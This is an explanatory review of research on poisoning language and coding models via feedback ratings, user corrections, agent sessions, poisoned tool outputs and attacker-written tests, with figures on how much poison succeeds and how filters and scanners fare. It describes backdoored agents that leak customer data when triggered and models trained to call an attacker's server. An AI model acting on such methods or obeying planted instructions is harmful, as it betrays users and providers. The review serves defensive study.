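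An API can also let the user make up replies that the model never gave. The customer's software often sends the whole conversation with each request, labeling which parts the model wrote, and nothing forces it to copy those parts faithfully.

If a provider trains on every reply it finds in a request, an attacker can write the replies the model learns from, and the results on direct poisoning apply almost unchanged. A provider can prevent this by training only on replies that its own servers generated, which it can check against its logs. Providers don't disclose in the terms of their data-sharing tiers whether they do this. Meta's permission covers both prompts and completions, so it includes invented replies, which are part of the prompt.

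A user can get around this check by asking the model to repeat a text word for word, because the provider's servers will then have generated it. But models already repeat text on request, so training on such an exchange should teach the next model little unless the provider discards the request and keeps only the reply.

A user who can't write any of the answers can still rate them. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists feedback poisoning as a separate threat from stealing a user's account or tampering with the model from inside the company.

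### Poisoned corrections

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, studied users who correct the model's code. For ethical reasons, they attacked a code-completion system they had built around a 350-million-parameter model rather than a commercial service. They had no real corrections to train it on, so they split open-source Python functions at random points. The first part stood for a user's unfinished code and the second for the completion as corrected by the user. They trained the model on five batches of these examples in turn, using a method designed to stop it forgetting earlier batches.

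The researchers then poisoned the last batch. One backdoor made the model suggest an outdated, insecure protocol for encrypted connections. Another made it advertise a different plotting library, and a third made it install a misspelt package, which an attacker could have filled with malware. With only nine poisoned examples among 85,082, the backdoors worked in 69%, 21% and 29% of tests. With about 85, each worked in at least 94% of tests.

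Nine is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in their main experiments. But this model was much smaller than most of theirs, it was trained on each poisoned example five times, and it had to learn only a short piece of code.

The effect of so few examples didn't last. When Sun and colleagues poisoned the first batch instead, the success rate of the most successful backdoor fell from 79% to 32% after one clean batch and to zero after two. With about 850 poisoned examples, two of the three backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean batches. Poisoning the fifth batch as well restored all the backdoors. An attacker on a data-sharing tier could keep submitting poisoned sessions for as long as the tier existed.

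Sun and colleagues also describe how an attacker could find out which corrections a provider accepts. The attacker submits harmless corrections of several kinds and, after the next update, checks which ones the model has learned. In their own system, this revealed that the filter rejected code with syntax errors but allowed comments.

These results apply to providers that train their models to reproduce users' corrected code. Cursor's real-time training uses users' reactions as rewards, so an attacker's correction would probably count as a judgment on the model's code rather than as text to imitate.

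### Rewarding an answer the model gives by chance

An attack called LLM Hypnosis, first described in July 2025, needs only prompts and ratings. The attacker tells the model to choose at random between an ordinary answer and a poisoned one, then gives a thumbs-up if the poisoned answer appears and a thumbs-down if the ordinary one does. If the provider uses these ratings for preference tuning, the next model may give the poisoned answer to people who simply ask the question.

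The random choice matters because of how preference tuning works. Each approval changes the weights to make the approved answer more likely, but the size of the change depends on how likely the answer already was. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the poisoned one with probability *p*. In this simplified case, each approval pushes the model towards the poisoned answer with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. If the attacker orders the model to give the poisoned answer, *p* is close to 1 and approving it changes almost nothing. If the model almost never gives it, each approval has a strong effect, but the attacker rarely gets to approve anything. The average effect per attempt is proportional to

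*p*(1 − *p*)

which is largest when *p* is one half.

This explains why the model becomes more likely to give the poisoned answer to the attacker's own prompt. It is less obvious why the change should spread to ordinary prompts. The same weights produce the answer in both cases, so making a sentence more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after similar ones. But the model might learn to pick that option only when someone asks for a random choice. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, models that had learned to use German when continuing lists of numbers showed no sign of using German elsewhere until the researchers added clean data.

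To test whether the change spread, LLM Hypnosis trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. Its main training method was KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it learns from single answers marked good or bad.

Some of the poisoned answers made false claims about an animal the researchers had invented. After training, they asked the model to choose between one of these claims and an ordinary statement. It chose the false claim 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5% before training. Random guessing would give 50%, so the training removed the model's strong tendency to reject the claim but didn't make it choose the claim reliably.

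The attack also worked when honest feedback outnumbered the poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. This is consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although they made up about 1% of the data in this test.

The most important result for coding models came from poisoned answers that turned off a standard security check on web connections. After training, the model also turned off the check in 60% of its open-ended answers, where it had to write the code itself. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model preferred the insecure code 53% of the time, up from 0% to 3%. The two tests differ, but the low starting figure suggests that the model seldom makes this mistake without the poison.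 The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a provider's routine tests might not have caught the problem.

The other kinds of poison did much worse in open-ended answers, where claims about invented animals and false news barely appeared. GPT-4o graded these answers for planted claims and for subtler signs of influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The subtler signs alone didn't count as a successful attack, so the attack may have slanted some answers that the grader didn't count.

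The gap has at least two possible explanations. A slight preference is enough for a model to choose one of two statements, but a false claim appears in an open-ended answer only if it becomes more likely than everything else the model might write. This was easier for the insecure code, which differed from normal code in only one small detail. The researchers also trained the models for the open-ended tests differently, with a learning rate one-fifth as high and three passes through the data instead of one, because the model could otherwise collapse under KTO. Some of the gap may therefore come from the training rather than the type of question.

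In the first version of the study, the researchers tested two factual prompts, four news headlines and one security flaw, all on one model. They contacted major providers and acknowledged that undisclosed filters might already stop the attack. No provider is known to have responded publicly, and no known study has repeated the experiment on a larger model. Providers sometimes train on ratings, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o episode.

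An attacker on a coding tier might not need to ask for a random choice. If the model already chooses the attacker's date library for one task in five, the attacker could submit ordinary tasks and approve the answers that use it. According to the formula, each attempt would be about two-thirds as effective as with an even choice (0.16 compared with 0.25), and the prompts would contain nothing suspicious. This variant seems to be untested, and honest users' ratings of the same kind of task would dilute its effect.

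### When a learned preference doesn't change the answers

The effect of LLM Hypnosis was far smaller when the researchers replaced KTO with DPO (direct preference optimization), a common method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. DPO tries to increase the gap

log *p*(approved answer) − log *p*(rejected answer)

compared with the model it started from. The gap can grow even if the approved answer stays rare. For example, the approved answer's probability might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 while the rejected answer's falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The model would then favour the approved answer by 20 to 1 but still almost never write it.

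This seems to have happened in a test by Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They wanted two models to criticise AI whenever it came up, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. In 10% of the training pairs, the approved answer was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information neutrally. Before training, Pythia-2.8B favoured the negative answer in 6.5% of these pairs and Qwen2.5-7B in 1.3%. Afterwards, both did so in about 99%. Yet on new prompts about AI, Pythia gave negative answers only 30% of the time and Qwen only 7%, up from 1% for both. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains the comparison between two answers and doesn't directly make the approved one likely.

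Measuring only whether a model has learned the poisoned preference would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. But DPO does not always protect a model from poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. They added the trigger to some of the prompts in an existing set of answer pairs and swapped the approved and rejected answers to those prompts. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%.

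The two results may differ because the attackers wanted different behaviours. A model can usually either comply with a harmful request or refuse it, so the poison only has to change which it does. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the poison had to make the models add an opinion that nobody had requested. Recommending one of several familiar libraries seems closer to the first behaviour, because the model has to choose some library anyway. Getting a model to recommend a library it has never used would be harder.

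### Earlier estimates of how much poison is needed

Researchers had studied poisoned preference data before LLM Hypnosis, often with paid annotators in mind. In the usual design, people compare two answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

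In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and then approves the more harmful of two answers. As in LLM Hypnosis, the attacker doesn't write the answers. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, reduced the reward model's accuracy in recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the reward model stayed about as accurate as before, even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

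The language model was much harder to poison. Models with up to 13 billion parameters needed about 5% poisoned data for the backdoor to reliably survive the second stage. In that stage the reward model rates new answers, so the attacker can no longer mislabel them directly. Less poison was enough when Rando and Tramèr trained the models for longer or limited the attack to one harmful topic. They also assumed that the developer would reuse the attacker's prompts in the second stage, so a provider that used different prompts might be harder to attack.

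In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker more control. They wrote poisoned answers with a language model and inserted them into public preference datasets. They wanted to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively without any trigger. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a dataset of 349,000 (about 1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (about 5%). After one round of reinforcement learning, the model produced the desired kind of mention at least twice as often in most experiments.

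This resembles a company promoting its own product through a coding model, but a user would find it harder to do. Baumgärtner and colleagues also included the poisoned answers in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model learned to imitate them before the reward model had any effect. The attack weakened when the two models learned from separate data.

Other researchers changed the style of a model's answers instead of their content. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises an attack called RankPoison, in which an annotator swaps preference labels so that a trigger word makes the model give unusually long answers. For a coding model sold by the token, this would raise customers' bills.

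The thresholds of 1% to 5% are hard to apply to a data-sharing tier because Rando and Tramèr varied the share of poisoned data but kept the dataset at about 42,500 conversations. An attack might therefore need 5% of the data, or it might need about 2,100 poisoned conversations however large the dataset is. A provider with ten million rated answers would be much safer in the first case, because an attacker would have to poison 500,000 of them.

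### Poison in more than one stage

Most of these experiments test one training stage at a time, but a provider may use a contributor's sessions in several. Sanderson and colleagues tested how the stages interact, using models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Poisoning only the supervised fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked well at first, but clean preference tuning reduced its success rate to nearly zero. The backdoor hadn't completely disappeared, however. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100%. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and the fine-tuning poison would have had no effect by itself.

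The interaction was stronger when the developer used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect alone. When the attacker also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, the attack produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. So a provider that tested each stage separately could conclude that both were safe.

| Experiment | Who writes the answers | Training method | Poison | Result |
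|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The attacker, through corrections | Fine-tuning | 9 of 85,082 examples | 21% to 69% attack success |
| LLM Hypnosis, insecure code | The model, choosing at random | KTO | 10% of 2,000 examples | 60% of open-ended answers |
| LLM Hypnosis, invented animal | The model, choosing at random | KTO | 10% of 2,000 examples | 51% to 65% on two-option questions, little effect on open-ended answers |
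| Wu and colleagues | The attacker | DPO | 10% of pairs | 7% and 30% of new answers |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Existing answers with swapped labels | DPO | 1.5% of pairs | 92.8% attack success |
| Rando and Tramèr | Existing answers with swapped labels | Reward model and reinforcement learning | About 5% of the data | Backdoor survives both stages |

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, out of their experiments because it gives users nothing to rate. Instead, a fixed rule scores the model's attempts, for instance by checking whether the code passes its tests. But if the provider took those tests from contributors' sessions, an attacker might still be able to influence the score.

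## Experiments with poisoned agent sessions and code repositories

A chat log contains what a user typed and what the model answered. An agent's session also contains files, web pages and command output. Much of this text comes from people who don't know about the provider's data-sharing tier. Any of it can change what the agent does next, and the provider may then train on what the agent did.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, explains that a model fine-tuned on agent sessions usually learns to reproduce only the agent's own turns (its reasoning, messages and tool calls). A malicious sentence in a file therefore does harm during fine-tuning only if the agent reacts to it badly and the provider trains on that reaction.

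### Malicious contributors and outsiders

A malicious contributor runs the session, so they choose the task, the files and the tools, and can start again whenever the agent doesn't do what they want.

Without an account, an outsider can still plant text in a web page, public library or tool that honest contributors' agents will read. But the outsider doesn't know which agents will read the text or what those agents will be working on, and can't retry a session that goes wrong.

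An outsider could affect many agents through a popular add-on. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes research in which a single malicious entry in a shared registry of agent skills could spread to every agent that automatically installs skills from it. Only some of those agents would belong to contributors, and the provider would select only some of the contributors' sessions for training.

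### Sessions with a harmful step added

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested versions of both routes on customer-service and web-browsing agents. They also tested a third attack, in which a developer unknowingly starts from a model that already has a backdoor. A contributor could not use this third attack against a provider that trains its own models.

The customer-service agent handled orders for a simulated shop. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, played the agent and GPT-4o played the customers. The researchers kept the 4,000 sessions in which the agent succeeded and used them to fine-tune smaller models.

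The researchers poisoned sessions directly by inserting a harmless-looking notice into a tool result, then adding an action in which the agent sent the customer's personal details to the attacker. The agent then finished the job as usual. With 200 poisoned sessions added to the training data (5%), Qwen2.5-7B leaked the details in 99.7% of tests that contained the notice.

The attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned sessions, but it succeeded 1.0% of the time with 80 and 97.1% of the time with 100. The researchers didn't vary the number of clean sessions, so we can't tell whether the attack needs about 100 poisoned sessions or about 2.5% of the data. The web agent was trained on individual steps instead of whole sessions. With 454 poisoned steps out of 45,000, the attack on it succeeded 99.1% of the time, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

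The backdoor also spread to work that the poisoned sessions didn't cover. After training on the shop data with 5% poison, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of triggered tests at a simulated airline. A 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in only 1% of them.

The poisoning was hard to detect from the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the shop tasks. This rose to 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean sessions and to 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poison. The six-point gap could be chance, since each figure comes from 345 attempts. A provider with no clean model to compare against would see only that its new model had improved.

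Training only on successful sessions wouldn't have helped either, because the agent did what the customer wanted in the poisoned ones too. A more disruptive attack was easier to notice. When Boisvert and colleagues trained the web agent to abandon its task and open the attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

The researchers then screened the poisoned data with four models built to detect harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the poison. The model that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean shop data, because customer conversations are full of addresses and card numbers.

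A contributor to a data-sharing tier would have less power than this attacker, who wrote the agent's harmful action into the session. The contributor would need the agent to take that action itself, unless the provider also trains on replies that the customer's software made up.

### Poison that arrives through a tool or a web page

In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues changed only what the agent read while they collected sessions. This method, which they call environment poisoning, is the closest published test of the outsider's route. In the shop, a tool that seemed to keep compliance records returned instructions to send the customer's details to a remote server. On the web, a page contained hidden instructions to report the user's goal to the attacker.

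The agents followed the instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the data from their sessions. In that data, 200 of the 4,000 shop sessions and 1,242 of the 54,000 web examples were poisoned. The web examples had passed a quality check, in which Llama 3.1 70B inferred a goal for each session and another copy of the model judged whether the agent's actions made sense for that goal.

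After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B leaked data in every shop test that contained the malicious instructions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 91.7% of the web tests. The shop model completed 43.8% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than the model trained on clean sessions.

But the trigger here was the malicious instructions themselves, which the models had already obeyed 17% and 41% of the time before any fine-tuning. The attack made an existing weakness much worse, which is less alarming than planting a new behaviour with a harmless-looking trigger. The outsider would still have to put the same text in front of the new model. Boisvert and colleagues do not report testing whether the models also became more likely to obey other malicious instructions.

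The best screening model caught 69% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones, but only 10% of the poisoned examples in the shop data. The researchers argue that the nearly 400 web examples it missed would still be enough for an attack, since 225 had some effect when they poisoned the data directly. That is plausible, but they didn't retrain a model on the filtered data, and the 225 examples used a different trigger and barely worked.

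The large models that obeyed the instructions date from 2024. On a data-sharing tier, the provider's current model would take their place, and newer models may obey less often. If the current model refuses, the session becomes an example of refusal for the next model to learn from, so a clumsy attack might improve the provider's defences. The researchers also chose how many sessions would contain the malicious text, which an outsider can't do.

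### When a provider pretrains on whole sessions

If the provider uses whole sessions for pretraining, the model learns directly from the files in them, so an outsider doesn't need the agent to obey anything. The best evidence on what such files could do comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that prose descriptions of a backdoor worked far better than sample conversations demonstrating it.

Their main result was based on the best of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command 50.9% of the time when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, and 1.8% of the time when it was a rare string. The 50.9% rate is still a serious failure for an agent that constantly reads file paths.

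Testing the model right after pretraining would have understated the danger. At that point, the attack with the file-path trigger succeeded on an average of 30% of prompts, again counting the best of 32 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, it succeeded on 92%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early figure to the model not yet knowing the conversation format. Fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent, and it then did what it had learned from the poisoned data.

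The clean training that followed pretraining included about 150,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 9,369 pairs of answers for preference tuning and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. Models pretrained without poison never ran the attacker's command. The poisoned models were about as capable as the clean ones, and after post-training they almost never ran the command without the trigger.

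However, the attack used about 500,000 documents, and much smaller amounts had little effect. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five further runs, with models of three sizes, and the attack never succeeded. Souly and colleagues had made models write gibberish with 250 documents, but that number was not enough to make these agents run a particular command. Hu and colleagues tested each of the five setups only once and used more training data for larger models, so the results don't establish how many documents an attacker would need.

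A contributor or outsider would have to get this material into a great many sessions and past any deduplication. Removing exact copies might not catch much of it, because the researchers generated the documents from 500,000 combinations of 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 styles. They did not test whether a model could learn to add a security flaw suited to the code it was editing, which would probably be more useful to someone attacking a coding model.

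### A coding agent whose attacker controls the training

Syros and colleagues attacked real coding agents, but they assumed an attacker with complete control of the training, who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for others to download.

The researchers had a large Qwen model solve about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code, then used the sessions to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. In the poisoned sessions, a trigger appeared in a tool result and the agent responded with a harmful command. Depending on the experiment, the command deleted the user's files, leaked the commands the user typed or gave the attacker remote access. The researchers paired every poisoned session with a clean copy that lacked the trigger, so that the model would learn to run the harmful command only when the trigger appeared.

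The backdoor usually worked on tasks like those in the training data, but getting it to work elsewhere took far more poisoned sessions. On five public repositories that weren't part of the training, it never worked when the poisoned sessions numbered 10% of the clean ones (about 240 poisoned sessions) or less. At 25%, average success ranged from 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the command. At 50%, or about 1,200 poisoned sessions, it ranged from 84% to 95%.

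No contributor to a large tier could plausibly supply a third or a half as many sessions as everyone else combined. Supplying 1,200 might be feasible, if the attack depends on the number of poisoned sessions rather than their proportion. Syros and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data, so their results don't show which matters.

The backdoor also depended on the agent's written reasoning. In the poisoned sessions, the agent noted that it had seen the trigger and was about to run the command. Without these notes, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. Contributors would struggle to add such notes because the provider's model writes the reasoning. The notes would also reveal the attack to anyone who read them.

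The researchers then briefly trained both models with reinforcement learning on clean coding tasks. The attack success rate in the smaller model was 96.2% after 12 training steps, slightly higher than before. In the larger model it was 83.8% after 22 steps, almost unchanged. A provider's own reinforcement learning would probably last much longer, so these runs show only that a small amount doesn't remove the backdoor.

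Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the ability the models had lost in the poisoned fine-tuning. That is fair for the smaller model, which fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from GitHub projects, and then recovered to 40.9%. The larger model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and did not recover, ending at 47.3%. Part of the problem was that it ran out of time in twice as many runs after the poisoned fine-tuning (92, up from 46). When the researchers exclude such runs, its final score is 57.9%, compared with 59.2% before the attack, though users do notice when an agent takes too long.

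| Experiment | Model | Training data | Baseline | Attack success | What a contributor couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, direct poisoning | Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 clean sessions, 200 poisoned | Clean training: 41.7% of tasks completed, against 35.4% with poison | 99.7% | Write the agent's actions |
| Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned tool | Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 sessions, 200 of them poisoned | 17% obeyed before training | 100% | Decide how many sessions contain the poison |
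| Hu and colleagues, file-path trigger | 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 100 billion tokens, about 500,000 poisoned documents | 0% without poison | 50.9% per attempt | Place documents directly in the pretraining data |
| Syros and colleagues, leaking commands | Qwen3.5-4B | About 2,400 clean sessions, 1,200 poisoned, 1,200 matched copies | 42.9% on SWE-bench Verified before training, 40.9% at the end | 94.8%, then 96.2% after reinforcement learning | Control the whole training process |

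All of these models are much smaller than a leading commercial one, and results from one model don't always hold for another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran published attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. One kind of backdoor that other researchers had reported to work almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

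### Why rewards can leave a backdoor alone or strengthen it

It may seem odd that reinforcement learning improves an agent's work without removing behaviour that harms its user. The reason is that the reward only measures the work. In GRPO, which Syros and colleagues used, the model attempts the same task several times. In the simplest version, the training signal for attempt *i* is

*r*ᵢ − *r̄*

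where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average reward of the group. Attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it become less likely.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a task and all of them pass the tests, but in one the agent also leaks a password. Every attempt gets a reward of 1, which equals the average, so the training signal is zero for all eight and nothing discourages the leak. Even a reward that penalized leaks would not help if the trigger never appeared in the training tasks, because there would be no leaks to penalize.

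Boisvert and colleagues saw the same result when they continued training their poisoned shop agent on 200 clean tasks with a reward for completing them. The agent's task completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 99.7%.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor if the harmful action helps the model earn its reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach models to send questions to an attacker's server, which returned correct answers. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server at most 0.2% of the time, so a routine check would probably have missed the behavior.

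Suppose the model answers 30% of questions correctly on its own and all of them with the server's help. In a group of eight attempts, one of which uses the server, the average reward is about 0.39. The attempt that uses the server gets a signal of +0.61, while the others average −0.09. Training therefore favours using the server, even though nobody has tampered with the questions or the scoring.

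In the experiment, Qwen3-8B didn't contact the server during the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning. It then quickly learned to do so on nearly every training question and on about 20% of new kinds of question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, reached 98% on training questions and 13% on new kinds. When the fine-tuning data contained less poison, the same reinforcement learning didn't make Qwen3-8B contact the server more often.

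The server could also influence what the model wrote without the server's help. When the server's answers came with insecure code for the model to copy, the share of insecure code in Qwen3-8B's answers to new prompts rose from 6% to 72%. An unpoisoned model stayed at 2%. The researchers tried a similar attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer, but the model identified it as an advertisement and refused to copy it.

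This attack depends heavily on how the provider trains the model. The training environment must let the model reach the attacker's server, so blocking internet access during training would stop the attack. The server must also have the correct answers. Lai and colleagues used public questions and stored the answer to every one on the server. For private coding tasks, the attacker would need a system that solves them better than the model being trained. The attacker would also have to establish the model's initial habit of contacting the server by getting the provider to fine-tune it on sessions in which the agent does so.

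### Tasks and tests supplied by an attacker

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor that weakened models' safety training. They added about 200 poisoned tasks, roughly 2% of the data, to mathematics, science or coding exercises, and did not change the program that scored the answers. Supplying tasks is closer to what a contributor can do than supplying answers, but the attack would work only if the provider turned contributors' prompts into exercises.

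Such an exercise might also include the contributor's own code, installation scripts and tests. There is some evidence that controlling the training environment is enough to plant a backdoor. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack that plants backdoors in robot-control systems by tampering with the training simulator, without changing or seeing the rewards, though those systems are very different from language models.

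An attacker who controlled the tests could influence the model more directly. In the date-printing example, the attacker could write tests that accept only code using the attacker's date library. Otherwise correct code that used another library would fail, so training would push the model towards the attacker's. No known published study has tested this with contributed repositories. A provider could make this attack harder by writing its own tests or by discarding tasks whose tests check for something the request doesn't mention.

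### What passing tests leaves out

Even tests that no one has tampered with can reward insecure code, because most of them check only that a program handles ordinary input correctly, and security depends on how it handles unexpected input. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) makes this point about software patches, which can contain malicious logic in a branch of the code that the tests never run.

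*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that the model Kimi 2.6 wrote to reassemble network messages that arrive in pieces. All three passed all the public tests, yet 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs put the pieces in order and joined them without checking for overlaps, which an attacker can exploit. The model's notes on the protocol mentioned the overlap rule, but the tests only rewarded correct reassembly, and a secure program sometimes has to refuse to reassemble a message.

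Feedback from tests can even make a program less secure. In the same study, attacks on web-server code written by another model, MiniMax 2.5, succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% of the time when it could revise its code until the tests passed. A change that makes a failing test pass can introduce a new vulnerability in the same part of the program.

Adding security tests to the reward is an obvious improvement, but the tests have to attack the running program. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) found that many tests in an existing collection only search the source code for a certain word or error message. A program that still has the flaw could pass some of these tests if it contained the right comment, and a model rewarded for passing them could learn to write that comment.

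*AuraForge* (2026) describes a more careful method for training coding agents. One agent studies the public record of a vulnerability and works out what a secure program must prevent. Another writes tests and checks that they fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) instead lowers the reward when code passes its tests but an automatic scanner finds a serious problem. Either method could penalise a backdoor that makes the model write a familiar kind of flaw, provided the trigger appears during training, but neither would penalise a preference for the attacker's date library if the library's code is sound.

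## Tests of filters and other defences

A provider can look for poison in the data before training, or for its effects in the model afterwards. Both approaches have worked well against attacks that leave an obvious mark, such as an odd word in every poisoned example, but have done much worse when each example looks ordinary.

### Duplicates and outliers

Removing duplicates would stop an attacker who submitted the same session 250 times, but not one who had a language model write 250 versions of it. No known study has measured how much poison this step removes. It also discards a little honest data, since many students may submit the same exercise.

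Outlier filters remove examples that differ from the rest. One method, spectral signatures, comes from image recognition. The provider first trains a model on all the data, including any poison, and records the model's internal representation of each example *x*, a long list of numbers written *R*(*x*). After subtracting the average representation *R̄*, it finds the direction *v* in which the examples vary most. Each example gets the score

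(*v* · (*R*(*x*) − *R̄*))²

If the poisoned examples share a feature that clean ones lack, they may lie far out in this direction, so the provider deletes the examples with the highest scores. Activation clustering uses similar representations but sorts the examples into two groups, in the hope that one will contain the poison.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on poison without a trigger. The dataset had 1,610 Python tasks, 375 of which came with both a secure and an insecure solution. Each poisoned example kept the task description but used the insecure code, which did the same job as the secure version. Neither method could reliably separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones in any of three small code models, which is unsurprising because an insecure function looks much like any other.

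Triggers are easier to find. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, built a filter called KillBadCode around a simple statistical model of ordinary code. The filter deletes one token at a time from the suspect code and checks whether the rest becomes more predictable. An inserted trigger usually doesn't fit the surrounding code, so deleting it makes the rest more predictable. Deleting a normal token sometimes does too, so the filter adds up each token's effect across the whole dataset before deciding which tokens are triggers. It then removes every example that contains one.

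In 20 tests covering five ways of poisoning code, KillBadCode caught all of the poisoned examples but also removed an average of 8.3% of the clean ones. In a million sessions, 500 of them poisoned, a filter with these error rates would delete all 500 along with about 83,000 clean sessions, so more than 99% of its deletions would be mistakes.

The loss would probably be greatest for unusual work, such as sessions in rare programming languages or on old systems with strange naming rules. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) adds that clustering and token-level filters can remove or alter keywords, punctuation and parts of names that legitimate code needs.

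Deleting unusual honest sessions can also help an attacker. In the earlier example, an obscure language had only 100 honest sessions about dates, and the model chose the attacker's library in 71% of tasks. If a filter deleted half of the honest sessions and missed the poison, that share would rise to 83%. A provider could have people review the flagged sessions instead of deleting them, but reading 83,000 agent sessions would take a very long time.

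### Security scanners

Static analysis checks code for flaws without running it. Semgrep, the scanner that Improta tested, compares source code with patterns for known vulnerabilities. It is fast, works on fragments that wouldn't run by themselves, and doesn't require the provider to train a model first.

A scanner can catch crude poison, such as the weak encryption setting that Schuster and colleagues planted. It also catches flaws that honest developers leave in their code, so it would be useful even without an attack. But on Improta's dataset, the scanner Semgrep missed some of the insecure code and flagged some of the secure code. An attacker can also disguise the flaw, as in the CodeBreaker attack. A strict scanner would also remove much legitimate security work, since people who test defences or teach programming often write vulnerable code on purpose.

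A vulnerability scanner can't detect poison that isn't a vulnerability. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents a way for programmers to discourage unauthorised training on their code by adding poison that doesn't change what the code does. CodeQL, another scanner, gave identical alerts for the clean and poisoned versions of 984 code samples. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise the poison, using 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned. No setting gave a useful balance, because those that caught more poison also flagged too much clean code.

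### A language model as the judge

Unlike a scanner, a language model can read a whole session and consider what it would teach a model trained on it. Boisvert and colleagues' screening models missed most of the poison, but nobody had told them what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a full description of the attack.

The researchers started with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday requests. They instructed a teacher model to admire one of four targets (Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to keep its answers short. They then discarded every answer that seemed to refer to the target, using about 100 search patterns per target and a language model that checked each answer three times. The remaining data looked like examples for teaching a model to be concise. One answer in the pro-UK set, for example,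 explains an API as "A software intermediary."

The researchers fine-tuned other models, the students, on these answers. They then asked each student to name its favourite religion, country or leader, using 50 variations of the question, and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean answers almost never named it. The researchers tested two teachers and four students from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and the attack worked in nearly every combination. But GPT-4.1 couldn't produce effective pro-Stalin data, perhaps because it wouldn't take on the role.

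Phantom Transfer works without the shared starting weights that subliminal learning largely depends on, but its strength is hard to predict. In a further test on 20,000 answers written by Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B learned to name Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time. Gemma 4 12B learned to name them 6% and 38% of the time.

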